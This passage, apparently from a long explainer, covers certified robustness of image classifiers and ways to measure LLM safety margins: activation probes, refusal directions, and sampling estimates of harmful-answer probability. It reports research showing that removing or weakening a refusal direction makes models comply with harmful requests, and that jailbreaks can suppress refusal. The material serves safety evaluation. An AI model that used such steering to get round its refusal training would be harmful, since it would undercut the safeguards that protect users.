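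This formula turns a score margin into a distance, but only if L is known and small. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value for L, but usually a hugely pessimistic one. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, and a score margin of 20 guarantees a radius of only about 0.00001. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can amplify a change at all, and train them to produce large score margins under that restriction. (Attention layers, on which language models depend, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, which is one obstacle to similar guarantees for text.)

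The same reasoning can help detect attacks. An attacker who can move an image only a short distance can't take it far past the boundary, so the altered image will have a small score margin. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a small margin as a warning sign.

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels an image of a truck as a cat, the certificate shows only that the network will also label slightly altered versions of the image as cats. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test images for which the network's label is both correct and certified at a given radius.

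### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certified radius without requiring knowledge of the network's internals. It adds random noise to every pixel in many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. For two classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the decision can't change within a Euclidean distance of

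R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. An attacker who shifts the image shifts the whole cloud, and the decision changes only when at least half of the shifted cloud gets the other label. We know only that 1% of the original cloud gets the other label. In the worst case, this 1% lies entirely in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16 units, from the centre. Half of the cloud crosses it only when the centre reaches it, so any shift shorter than 1.16 units leaves the decision unchanged. Engineers use the same normal curve in the other direction to convert a reliability index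 into a failure probability.

With more than two classes, the formula also uses the runner-up's probability, q:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If p is 0.99 and q is 0.01, the radius is again 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because some network with the same probabilities would change its decision just beyond that radius.

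Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so evaluators estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many samples. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and every sampled copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on p is 0.933 with 100 copies, which certifies a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9.

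*RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. It trains a second network to predict the probabilities instead, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also looks for substitutes that need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains another limitation, which is that the original network usually needs training on noisy images. Otherwise it misclassifies too many of the noisy copies to certify a useful radius.

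Adding more noise can allow a larger radius to be certified, but it also hides detail in the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using noise of 0.25. For a radius of 3, they needed noise of 1.0 and certified only 12%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with the lower noise and 44% with the higher.

### How robust are current image classifiers?

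The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The newest of these robust models date from 2024. The best of them on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The 98 models in this test averaged 53.4% under attack.

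Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of images correctly. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Certified results have also improved. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks with up to two billion parameters in which no layer amplifies a change in its input. The table lists its results alongside Bunzel's figures and the 2019 smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues.

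| Test set | Evidence | Largest change allowed | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack, best model | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Proof, LipNeXt | Euclidean distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Proof, LipNeXt | Euclidean distance 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Attack, average of 30 models | 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% |
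| ImageNet | Proof, LipNeXt | Euclidean distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Proof, smoothing (2019) | Euclidean distance 1 | 57% | 37% |

The attacks and proofs allow different changes to an image, so their figures are not directly comparable. A Euclidean distance of 0.42 allows 182 pixel values to change by 8 levels each, while the attack on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 values by that amount. On ImageNet, a distance of 1 allows 1,000 values to change by 8 levels, which few people would notice.

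Smoothing certified more ImageNet images at this distance in 2019 than LipNeXt does in 2026. But smoothing needs thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, while LipNeXt needs one run and its guarantee is deterministic.

### Can the score margin stand in for the input margin?

Running an attack or computing a smoothing certificate for every image is too slow for many uses. The score margin takes no extra computation, so it would be a convenient substitute if images with small score margins were also closest to the boundary.

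Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* on 32 networks trained to be robust, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They call a network margin-consistent if score margin and input margin rank images in the same order. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some cut-off on the score margin separates the images within that distance of the boundary from all the others.

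The input margins were estimated with an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, run on each of 10,000 test images. As a check, the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 was compared with the accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

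Kendall's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For 30 of the 32 networks, the correlation between ranking images by score margin and by input margin was between 0.68 and 0.85. For a random pair of images in these networks, the one with the larger score margin also had the larger input margin about 84% to 93% of the time.

The score margin was also good at identifying vulnerable images, which a change of 8/255 or less could move into another class. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of them, it wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images, depending on the network. That false alarm rate is low enough for choosing which images to check more carefully, but too high for rejecting images automatically.

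The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same cut-off rule flagged about 83% of their robust images. Neither network was unusually fragile, and one resisted attack on 64% of images, more than most of the networks in the study. Both were trained with methods that deliberately enlarge the input margin. This may have weakened the relationship between score and distance, but two cases are too few to tell. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training a small additional network to predict the input margin from the activations, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

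Even where the method works, it can only rank images within one network, not compare networks. The cut-off for catching 95% of vulnerable images was a score margin of 1.69 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another. An image with a score margin of 5 would pass in the first and be flagged in the second. The second network, with the higher cut-off, was less robust and resisted attack on 37% of images, compared with 61% for the first. Scores can differ in scale between real networks, as they did in the linear example when multiplied by 10.

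The results also have little relevance to ordinary networks, where nearly every image is so close to the boundary that ranking them is useless. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to microscope images of lung tumours, makes the same point. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test whether an attacker who knows about the score check could evade it.

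Researchers now also use score margins to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) generates adversarial examples only for selected training images, prioritizing those with small score margins on the grounds that they lie close to the boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the score margin as a common measure for selecting images this way. However, the evidence for margin consistency comes from networks that had finished robust training, so margin consistency may not hold early in training, when the network is not yet robust.

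### Margins and accuracy on new images

Researchers have also studied whether margins predict how well a network will do on new, unaltered images. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. If a network with wide margins has a small gap, as the theory of support vector machines suggests, developers could estimate the gap from the training images alone.

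Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, trained 756 networks of three kinds. They varied the size, training settings and, for some networks, the share of wrong labels, so that the gap between training and test accuracy ranged from 1 to 75 points. They used the straight-line formula to estimate each training image's distance from the boundary, both at the input and in the activations of three later layers. They summarized the distances at each of these four places with five statistics, then used a simple regression to predict the gap from the resulting 20 numbers per network.

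Distances between activations need a correction for scale. In a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every decision unchanged, but makes distances at the first of the two layers ten times larger. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the overall spread of the activations at that layer.

The regression accounted for 94%, 87% and 97% of the variation in the gap for the three kinds of network, and for 90%, 81% and 96% in networks left out of the fitting. But each regression was fitted to one kind of network and one data set, so these results don't show that a formula learned from one kind would work for another.

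The input margin alone is a much weaker guide. Mouton and colleagues tested it on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, divided into eight groups. Within each group, they compared the networks' ranking by average input margin on training images with their ranking by test accuracy. The average Kendall correlation was only 0.24, and in two groups it was negative. Margins measured in the activations did better, averaging 0.51 for the first layer and 0.42 for all layers combined.

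Mouton and colleagues' explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels at the edge are always black. Brightening them may change a network's decision, but this has no effect on its accuracy on ordinary digits. The researchers therefore measured the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. The average correlation rose to 0.66, but was still only 0.23 in the worst group.

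The shortest distance to the boundary is therefore the right measure of robustness to an attacker who can change any pixel, including the black ones at the edge. The boundary is usually further away in the directions in which real images vary, so the shortest distance is a poor predictor of how often the network will misclassify them.

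## Can a language model's margin be measured as a distance between internal activations?

The smallest change to a prompt is hard to define, because text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. But the distance between two lists of activations is easy to calculate, so several research groups look for a boundary that separates the activations of safe cases from those of unsafe ones. The activation margin is the signed distance from a list of activations to this estimated boundary, positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side.

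To estimate the boundary, researchers run prompts labeled safe or unsafe through the model. They usually record the activation at the end of each prompt, which gives one point per prompt at every layer. They then look for a surface that separates the safe points from the unsafe ones.

### Four ways to calculate a margin

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations of safe prompts average (6, 2), those of unsafe prompts average (2, 5), and a new prompt has the activation h = (5, 3).

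The simplest measure uses the line through the two averages. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives (4, −3), and dividing this by its length, 5, gives the difference-of-means direction, v = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of h on v is its position along that line:

projection = v · h = 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

Turning a projection into a margin requires choosing where on the line the boundary lies. The safe average has a projection of 3.6 and the unsafe average −1.4. If the boundary is halfway between them, at 1.1, the new prompt, with a projection of 2.2, has a margin of 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1.

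A linear classifier trained on the labelled activations, known as a linear probe, may draw a different boundary, because it takes account of individual examples as well as averages. It learns a weight for each coordinate, w, and a constant, b. The distance formula is the same as for a linear image classifier:

signed distance = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖.

If training produces w = (12, −5) and b = −32, the score at h is 60 − 15 − 32 = 13. The length of w is also 13, so the distance is 1.

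Another option is to compare how far the activation is from each average:

centroid margin = ‖h − unsafe average‖ − ‖h − safe average‖ = 3.606 − 1.414 ≈ 2.19.

This margin is zero on the same halfway boundary as before, where points are equally far from the two averages. Elsewhere it isn't the distance to that boundary, and it never exceeds the distance between the averages. For example, the points (10, −1) and (14, −4) lie beyond the safe average, 7.5 and 12.5 from the boundary, but both have a centroid margin of 5.

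The nearest-neighbour margin replaces the averages with the most similar labelled examples, so its boundary can bend around them:

nearest-neighbour margin = average distance to the k nearest unsafe examples − average distance to the k nearest safe examples.

*Geometry-Lite* uses eight safe and eight unsafe neighbours and measures cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. This distance ignores the activations' lengths. With just one safe neighbour at (4, 2) and one unsafe neighbour at (3, 4), the margin of h is 0.074 − 0.003 = 0.071.

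All four measures put h on the safe side, with margins of 1.1, 1, 2.19 and 0.071. Only the projection and the linear probe measure the distance to a boundary.

### Margins at every layer

*Geometry-Lite* calculates the linear, centroid and nearest-neighbour margins at every layer of a model. Its linear margin is the raw score, not divided by the length of w, so it isn't strictly a distance. *Geometry-Lite* condenses the margins into 39 numbers, such as the lowest margin at any layer and the share of layers at which the prompt falls on the unsafe side. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

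The experiments use nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and seven public collections of labelled prompts. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives averages over the nine models, first for new prompts from the collections used in training and then for a collection left out of training.

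| Method | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Difference-of-means projections at all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Linear probe scores at all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Many of the prompts behind these high scores are easy. In familiar collections, Geometry-Lite catches 75% of unsafe prompts when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and 41% when the threshold wrongly flags 1%.

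Most of the information comes from which side of the boundary a prompt is on and how far from the boundary it stays across the layers. Summaries of position alone reach an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar collections, so measuring how the margin changes between layers adds almost nothing.

The results for unfamiliar prompts cast more doubt on using the distance as a safety margin. *Geometry-Lite* measures separation by dividing the gap between the average safe and average unsafe margins by their combined spread, the same formula as the beam's reliability index. In tests that left each of three difficult collections out of training in turn, the linear probe's separation averaged 2.80 on the training prompts and 0.85 on the new ones. The centroid margin's separation fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. The linear probe lost its advantage on the new prompts, which suggests that much of the distance it measured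 was specific to the training prompts.

The centroid margin also worked better than the full set of measures in these three tests. Its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.821 for all 39 numbers. When each method wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts, the centroid margin caught 37.5% of unsafe ones and the full set caught 29.1%. Choosing a measure by its accuracy on familiar prompts would have ruled out the centroid margin.

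### One direction or several?

A projection measures safety as a position along a single line. In 2024, researchers found support for this view in open chat models. They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If one direction controls refusal, a model's margin on a harmful request is how far its activation can move along that direction before the model stops refusing.

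Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, reach a similar conclusion about the difference between safe and unsafe prompts. They tested eight small models, four of which generate text. At each layer, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the variation within each group:

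direction = (within-group covariance)⁻¹ × (difference of the averages).

The covariance records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary widely among prompts with the same label. The researchers selected the layer with the best separation on 100 validation prompts. They trained a linear probe at that layer, using 500 labelled prompts for each English subject area or task.

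They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags, and have a maximum of 1. A probe using activations from Llama 3.2 3B, the largest of the text-generating models, scored 0.99 on finance prompts, 0.98 on legal prompts, 0.80 to 0.83 on social media and 0.75 on subtle hate speech. The researchers conclude that a single direction fails to capture some subtle hate speech.

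Despite the "single direction" in the paper's title, Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new direction for each subject area, task and language, so their results don't show that the direction for finance would also identify hate speech. An evaluator who wanted one margin for all prompts would first have to show that these directions agree.

They also tried to show that the model uses the direction. They took the activations of unsafe prompts that the probe had correctly flagged, moved them a distance α towards the safe side, and ran the same probe again. The probe reclassified nearly all of them as safe at values of α below 4, while moves in random directions had little effect. But moving an activation a distance α straight towards a linear boundary reduces its distance to the boundary by exactly α, so the probe's classification must change once α exceeds the original distance. The experiment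 shows that most of the flagged prompts were less than four units from the boundary. It can't show that the direction influences the model's answers, because the researchers didn't have the model generate answers from the moved activations.

Other researchers have found several directions involved in refusal. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse a range of jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after training. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as accurately as a probe. Smaller directions responded to features of the wording, such as words that introduce a hypothetical story, and some affected the largest direction at later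 layers.

The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to each of the 100 largest directions, yet the best of these predicted refusal almost as well as the probe. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe combines several features into one direction. Two prompts may therefore be the same distance from the probe's boundary for different reasons, and a change of wording could affect them differently.

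In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for cones, which are sets of directions formed by mixing a few perpendicular basis directions in non-negative amounts, where every mixture also controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. They can't rule out other regions that control refusal.

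With several directions, a margin measured along one of them can be too large. Suppose refusal stops when an activation moves 4 units along the difference-of-means direction, or 3 units along another direction at right angles to it. An evaluator who measures only the difference-of-means direction will report a margin of 4, although the boundary is at most 3 units away. If smaller moves in the two directions add up, the boundary is the line

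x/4 + y/3 = 1,

and its nearest point is only 2.4 units away.

The figure of 2.4 assumes that movement in one direction leaves the other unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues found that this assumption can be false even when the directions are perpendicular. When they removed one refusal direction, the activations also became less aligned with another at later layers. They then searched for directions that control refusal without affecting each other in this way, and found several. This makes it harder to argue that the extra directions all reflect a single mechanism.

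*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The researchers calculated difference-of-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks the model can't do and of questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

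Removing a direction had a less uniform effect. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

The number of directions may also depend on the subject and on how developers trained the model. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fits separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, and finds that their directions lie mostly in a low-dimensional space with one dominant dimension. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) identifies repetitive training data as one cause of refusal geometry being concentrated in few directions. If most refusals in the data start with the same words, training tends to change the activations in fewer directions.

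One dominant direction may be enough to sort ordinary prompts. The evidence for several directions matters more when measuring a safety margin, which has to allow for an adversary who can use a minor direction if it leads to a nearer boundary.

### The problem of units

Even with the right directions, which boundary is nearest depends on the unit of distance. Suppose an activation is at the origin, with one boundary at x = 2 and another at y = 3. In raw units, the boundary at x = 2 is nearer. But if activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 along x and 1.5 along y, the boundaries are 2/0.5 = 4 and 3/1.5 = 2 standard deviations away, so the one at y = 3 is nearer.

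If both coordinates follow normal distributions, random variation will cross the boundary at x = 2 about 0.003% of the time and the boundary at y = 3 about 2.3% of the time. A distance between activations therefore needs the same standardisation that engineers apply to load and capacity.

Rescaling each coordinate separately, as *Geometry-Lite* does for its linear probe, ignores the way coordinates vary together. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the standardised distance to a linear boundary is

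|w · h + b| / √(wᵀΣw),

where the denominator is the standard deviation of the score. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. From the origin, the boundaries x + y = 4 and x − y = 4 are both 2.83 raw units away. But the coordinates usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. The boundary x + y = 4 is about 2.1 standard deviations away, and x − y = 4 is about 8.9.

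An evaluator also has to decide which variation to measure the margin against. Activations vary across all the prompts people send and, probably less, across harmless rephrasings of one prompt. The smaller variation gives a larger margin for the same activation and boundary. Neither choice accounts for an adversary, who may find a wording that moves the activations in a direction in which they rarely vary.

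Raw distances also can't be compared across layers, because activation vectors generally get longer as they pass through a model. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports this growth in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. A margin of 5 could therefore be large at an early layer and trivial at a late one.

The differences between models can be even greater. Joad and colleagues scaled their refusal directions to a length of 1 and looked for the smallest addition that made the model refuse harmful requests often without refusing too many harmless ones. They settled on 100 units for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 units for Llama 3 8B. A displacement of 10 units would be four times the chosen amount for Llama but a tenth of it for Gemma.

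Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but its values still aren't comparable between models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, measured how closely activations for harmful requests aligned with a refusal direction. The modified model Lexi-Uncensored-V2 scored 0.064 and gave harmful answers to 94% of test requests. The official Gemma 3 4B model scored lower, at 0.037, but gave harmful answers to only 23%.

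Huang and colleagues therefore compare each model with the official release from the same family. They convert any loss of alignment into a score from 0 to 100, using other models from that family whose attack success rates they have already measured. Every official release gets about 98 points, whatever its attack success rate, so Gemma gets the same score as the official Llama and Qwen models. The score can show that a modified model has moved away from its original, but not whether the original had an adequate margin.

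### Where the model's behaviour changes

A probe's boundary separates labelled examples, and it need not be where the model switches from refusing to complying. Accuracy on new prompts shows how often the boundary puts them on the correct side, but doesn't confirm the distances. The training data often don't determine the boundary's exact position. Ermellino and colleagues trained each English-language probe on 500 prompts, while activations have 1,536 coordinates even in the smallest Qwen model that Wollschläger and colleagues tested. With fewer points than coordinates, many flat boundaries can separate the training examples perfectly. The measured margins depend on which one the training method selects.

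A more basic problem is that the labels in *Geometry-Lite* describe the prompt, not the model's answer. A very negative margin therefore means that a request resembles known dangerous requests, which a model with good refusal training may be especially reliable at refusing. The greater danger may come from a disguised harmful request, whose activation lies close to those of harmless prompts. For a harmful request, an activation deeper inside the "unsafe" side might then mean that the model is further from complying, which is the opposite of what the sign suggests.

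Recognising harm and refusing can also involve different directions. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal disappeared although the activations still indicated a harmful request. A probe trained to recognise harmful prompts could therefore show an unchanged margin while the model complied. For this reason, Huang and colleagues call their difference of averages a refusal direction but don't assume that it separates refusing from recognising harm.

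Researchers could instead label activations by what the model did. Comparing harmful requests that it refused with those it answered would give a boundary closer to the one between safe and unsafe output. But a model with a large margin would produce few harmful answers, so the estimate would be least certain for the safest models.

The change from refusal to compliance may not be gradual either. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations around circles of constant length and measured how the next layers stretched or compressed the space between neighbouring points. They found basins, where the layers pull activations closer together, separated by ridges, where the layers push them apart. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from compliant answers tended to lie in one basin along the refusal direction, and activations from refusals in another. Moving one token's activation into the refusal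 basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

This evidence about refusal comes from a few example requests. The researchers tested the idea more thoroughly by making a model switch from English to Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, they adjusted each push so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, and the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time. Pushing every activation by the best fixed distance gave 74.8%. The basins are therefore informative, but the improvement was modest, so a fixed distance was already a fairly good guide.

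If refusal works the same way, later layers would correct a small displacement within the refusal basin, but a slightly larger one could cross the ridge and change the whole answer. The relevant margin would be the distance to the ridge, and training a probe on labelled prompts would not necessarily place its boundary there.

*MMAligner* (2026), which studies models that accept images as well as text, comes closer to measuring a behavioural boundary. The researchers increased the strength of activations along a safety direction until the models began refusing even harmless inputs. They estimated a threshold for each sample and used the median as the refusal boundary. The boundary was further away in LLaVA-NeXT, which has weaker safety training.

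A median describes the typical sample, but half of the samples have lower thresholds, and a safety margin should protect the ones that cross first. The experiment also measures the push needed to cause a refusal, whereas for a harmful request an evaluator needs to know the push that would stop one, which could be larger or smaller.

Even an accurate distance to the behavioural boundary would not account for random sampling. The activation at the end of a prompt is the same in every run, apart from rounding differences, even when the answers differ. The distance at that point therefore can't, on its own, give the probability of a harmful answer.

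## Can the margin be measured as the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt?

Harm probability takes the random sampling of answers into account. For a fixed model, prompt, judge and set of sampling settings, it is the total probability of all the answers that the judge would label harmful:

p = sum of P(y) over every answer y that the judge labels harmful,

where P(y) is the probability of the answer y. Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a request: two refusals with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, a vague harmful answer with 0.009 and a detailed one with 0.001. The harm probability is 0.01. With a stricter judge that objects only to the detailed answer, it is 0.001.

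The probability of a harmful answer has the same meaning in every model, unlike a distance between activations. An evaluator can therefore compare two models on one prompt, as long as the judge and the sampling settings are the same.

### From a probability to a distance

A margin should grow as a system gets safer, but harm probability shrinks. Taking −log₁₀ p reverses the direction, and each extra unit then means that harmful answers are ten times rarer. Another option is to run the engineers' calculation backwards and find the reliability index that matches the probability:

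β = −Φ⁻¹(p).

| Harm probability p | −log₁₀ p | Matching β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3.72 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6 | 4.75 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9 | 6.00 |

Kapoor and colleagues estimated probabilities of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The negative base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are 2.7 and 0.7, and the corresponding β values are 2.9 and 0.8.

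A model's β can't be compared with structural targets, because it applies to a single answer, while the proposed target of 4.2 for buildings applies to a year of service. A model with a β of 4.2 on some request would give about a dozen harmful answers if people sent that request a million times.

Converting p to β also adds no information. Unlike the beam's β, a β calculated from p does not identify a most probable point of failure. It describes random variation in the answers to one fixed prompt, but an attacker changes the prompt, and p can change with it. Two prompts can both have a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 even though changing one word raises the first prompt's probability to 1 in 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

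### Why plain sampling is too slow

An evaluator can estimate p by sampling n answers, counting the k that the judge labels harmful, and dividing k by n. When harm is rare, k is usually zero, and an estimate of zero doesn't show how small p is. If p were 0.3%, 1,000 answers would still contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An evaluator who sees 1,000 harmless answers can therefore rule out only values of p above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

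The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. For a two-sided interval with 95% confidence, its limits are the values of p that satisfy:

- lower limit: the chance of k or more harmful answers in n is 2.5%;
- upper limit: the chance of k or fewer harmful answers in n is 2.5%.

When k is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 1,000 answers the upper limit is 0.37%, slightly more than the 0.3% above, because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error equally between the two limits. With 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, nearly a fourfold range.

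Ruling out a harm probability above p takes about 3/p harmless answers in a row, or 30,000 for 1 in 10,000 and 3 million for 1 in a million. Estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p answers, because the evaluator needs to see about 100 harmful ones. Even a short list of prompts can take a lot of computing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of a defence on 50 prompts, with Clopper-Pearson limits calculated from one million samples per prompt. The full set of tests took roughly two weeks on eight GPUs.

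### Harm that appears after thousands of samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harm goes undetected when only one answer per request is checked. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five open models without any jailbreak. For each request they generated one answer by greedy decoding and 10,000 by sampling at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

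| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 samples Llama has given harmful answers to 32 more requests than Qwen.

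Judge errors could inflate the right-hand column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, 63% of the requests would seem to produce harm even from a model that never did. The judge's rate of random false alarms on Olmo's answers can't be much above 1 in 50,000, because it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of Olmo's requests. The rate could be higher for models that write longer or more ambiguous refusals. Nobody can reliably measure a harm probability smaller than the judge's rate of false alarms.

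### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by drawing them from a different model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the difference. Each answer gets a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal, and the estimate is

estimated p = average of [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y),

where Q(y) is the answer's probability under the proposal and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

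Suppose a model refuses a request 99.99% of the time. It gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00002 and harmful answer B with probability 0.00008, so the total probability of harm, p, is 0.0001. With 500 plain samples, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the evaluator instead samples from a proposal distribution that gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4, both answers are 5,000 times as likely as before, so each has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, and the estimate of p is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of less than 5%.

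The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful answer the original model can, but how much it varies from run to run depends on the proposal. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios at each token, so small differences build up. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens.

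To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues weaken the refusal direction in the original model's activations. Weakening it more produces harmful answers more often, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original. One mixes the original model's next-token probabilities with the altered model's. If the original's share of the mixture is 20%, no token can multiply the weight by more than 5. The other setting returns to the original model after a certain number of tokens. From then on, the proposal and the original give each token the same probability, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

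The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Nobody can sample from it directly, because that would require knowing all the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues approximate it with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers under randomly chosen settings and weight the harmful ones by how likely they are under the original model. They then select the settings that make these weighted answers most probable. For each model, they fit the proposal on 10% of the requests and use it for all the requests.

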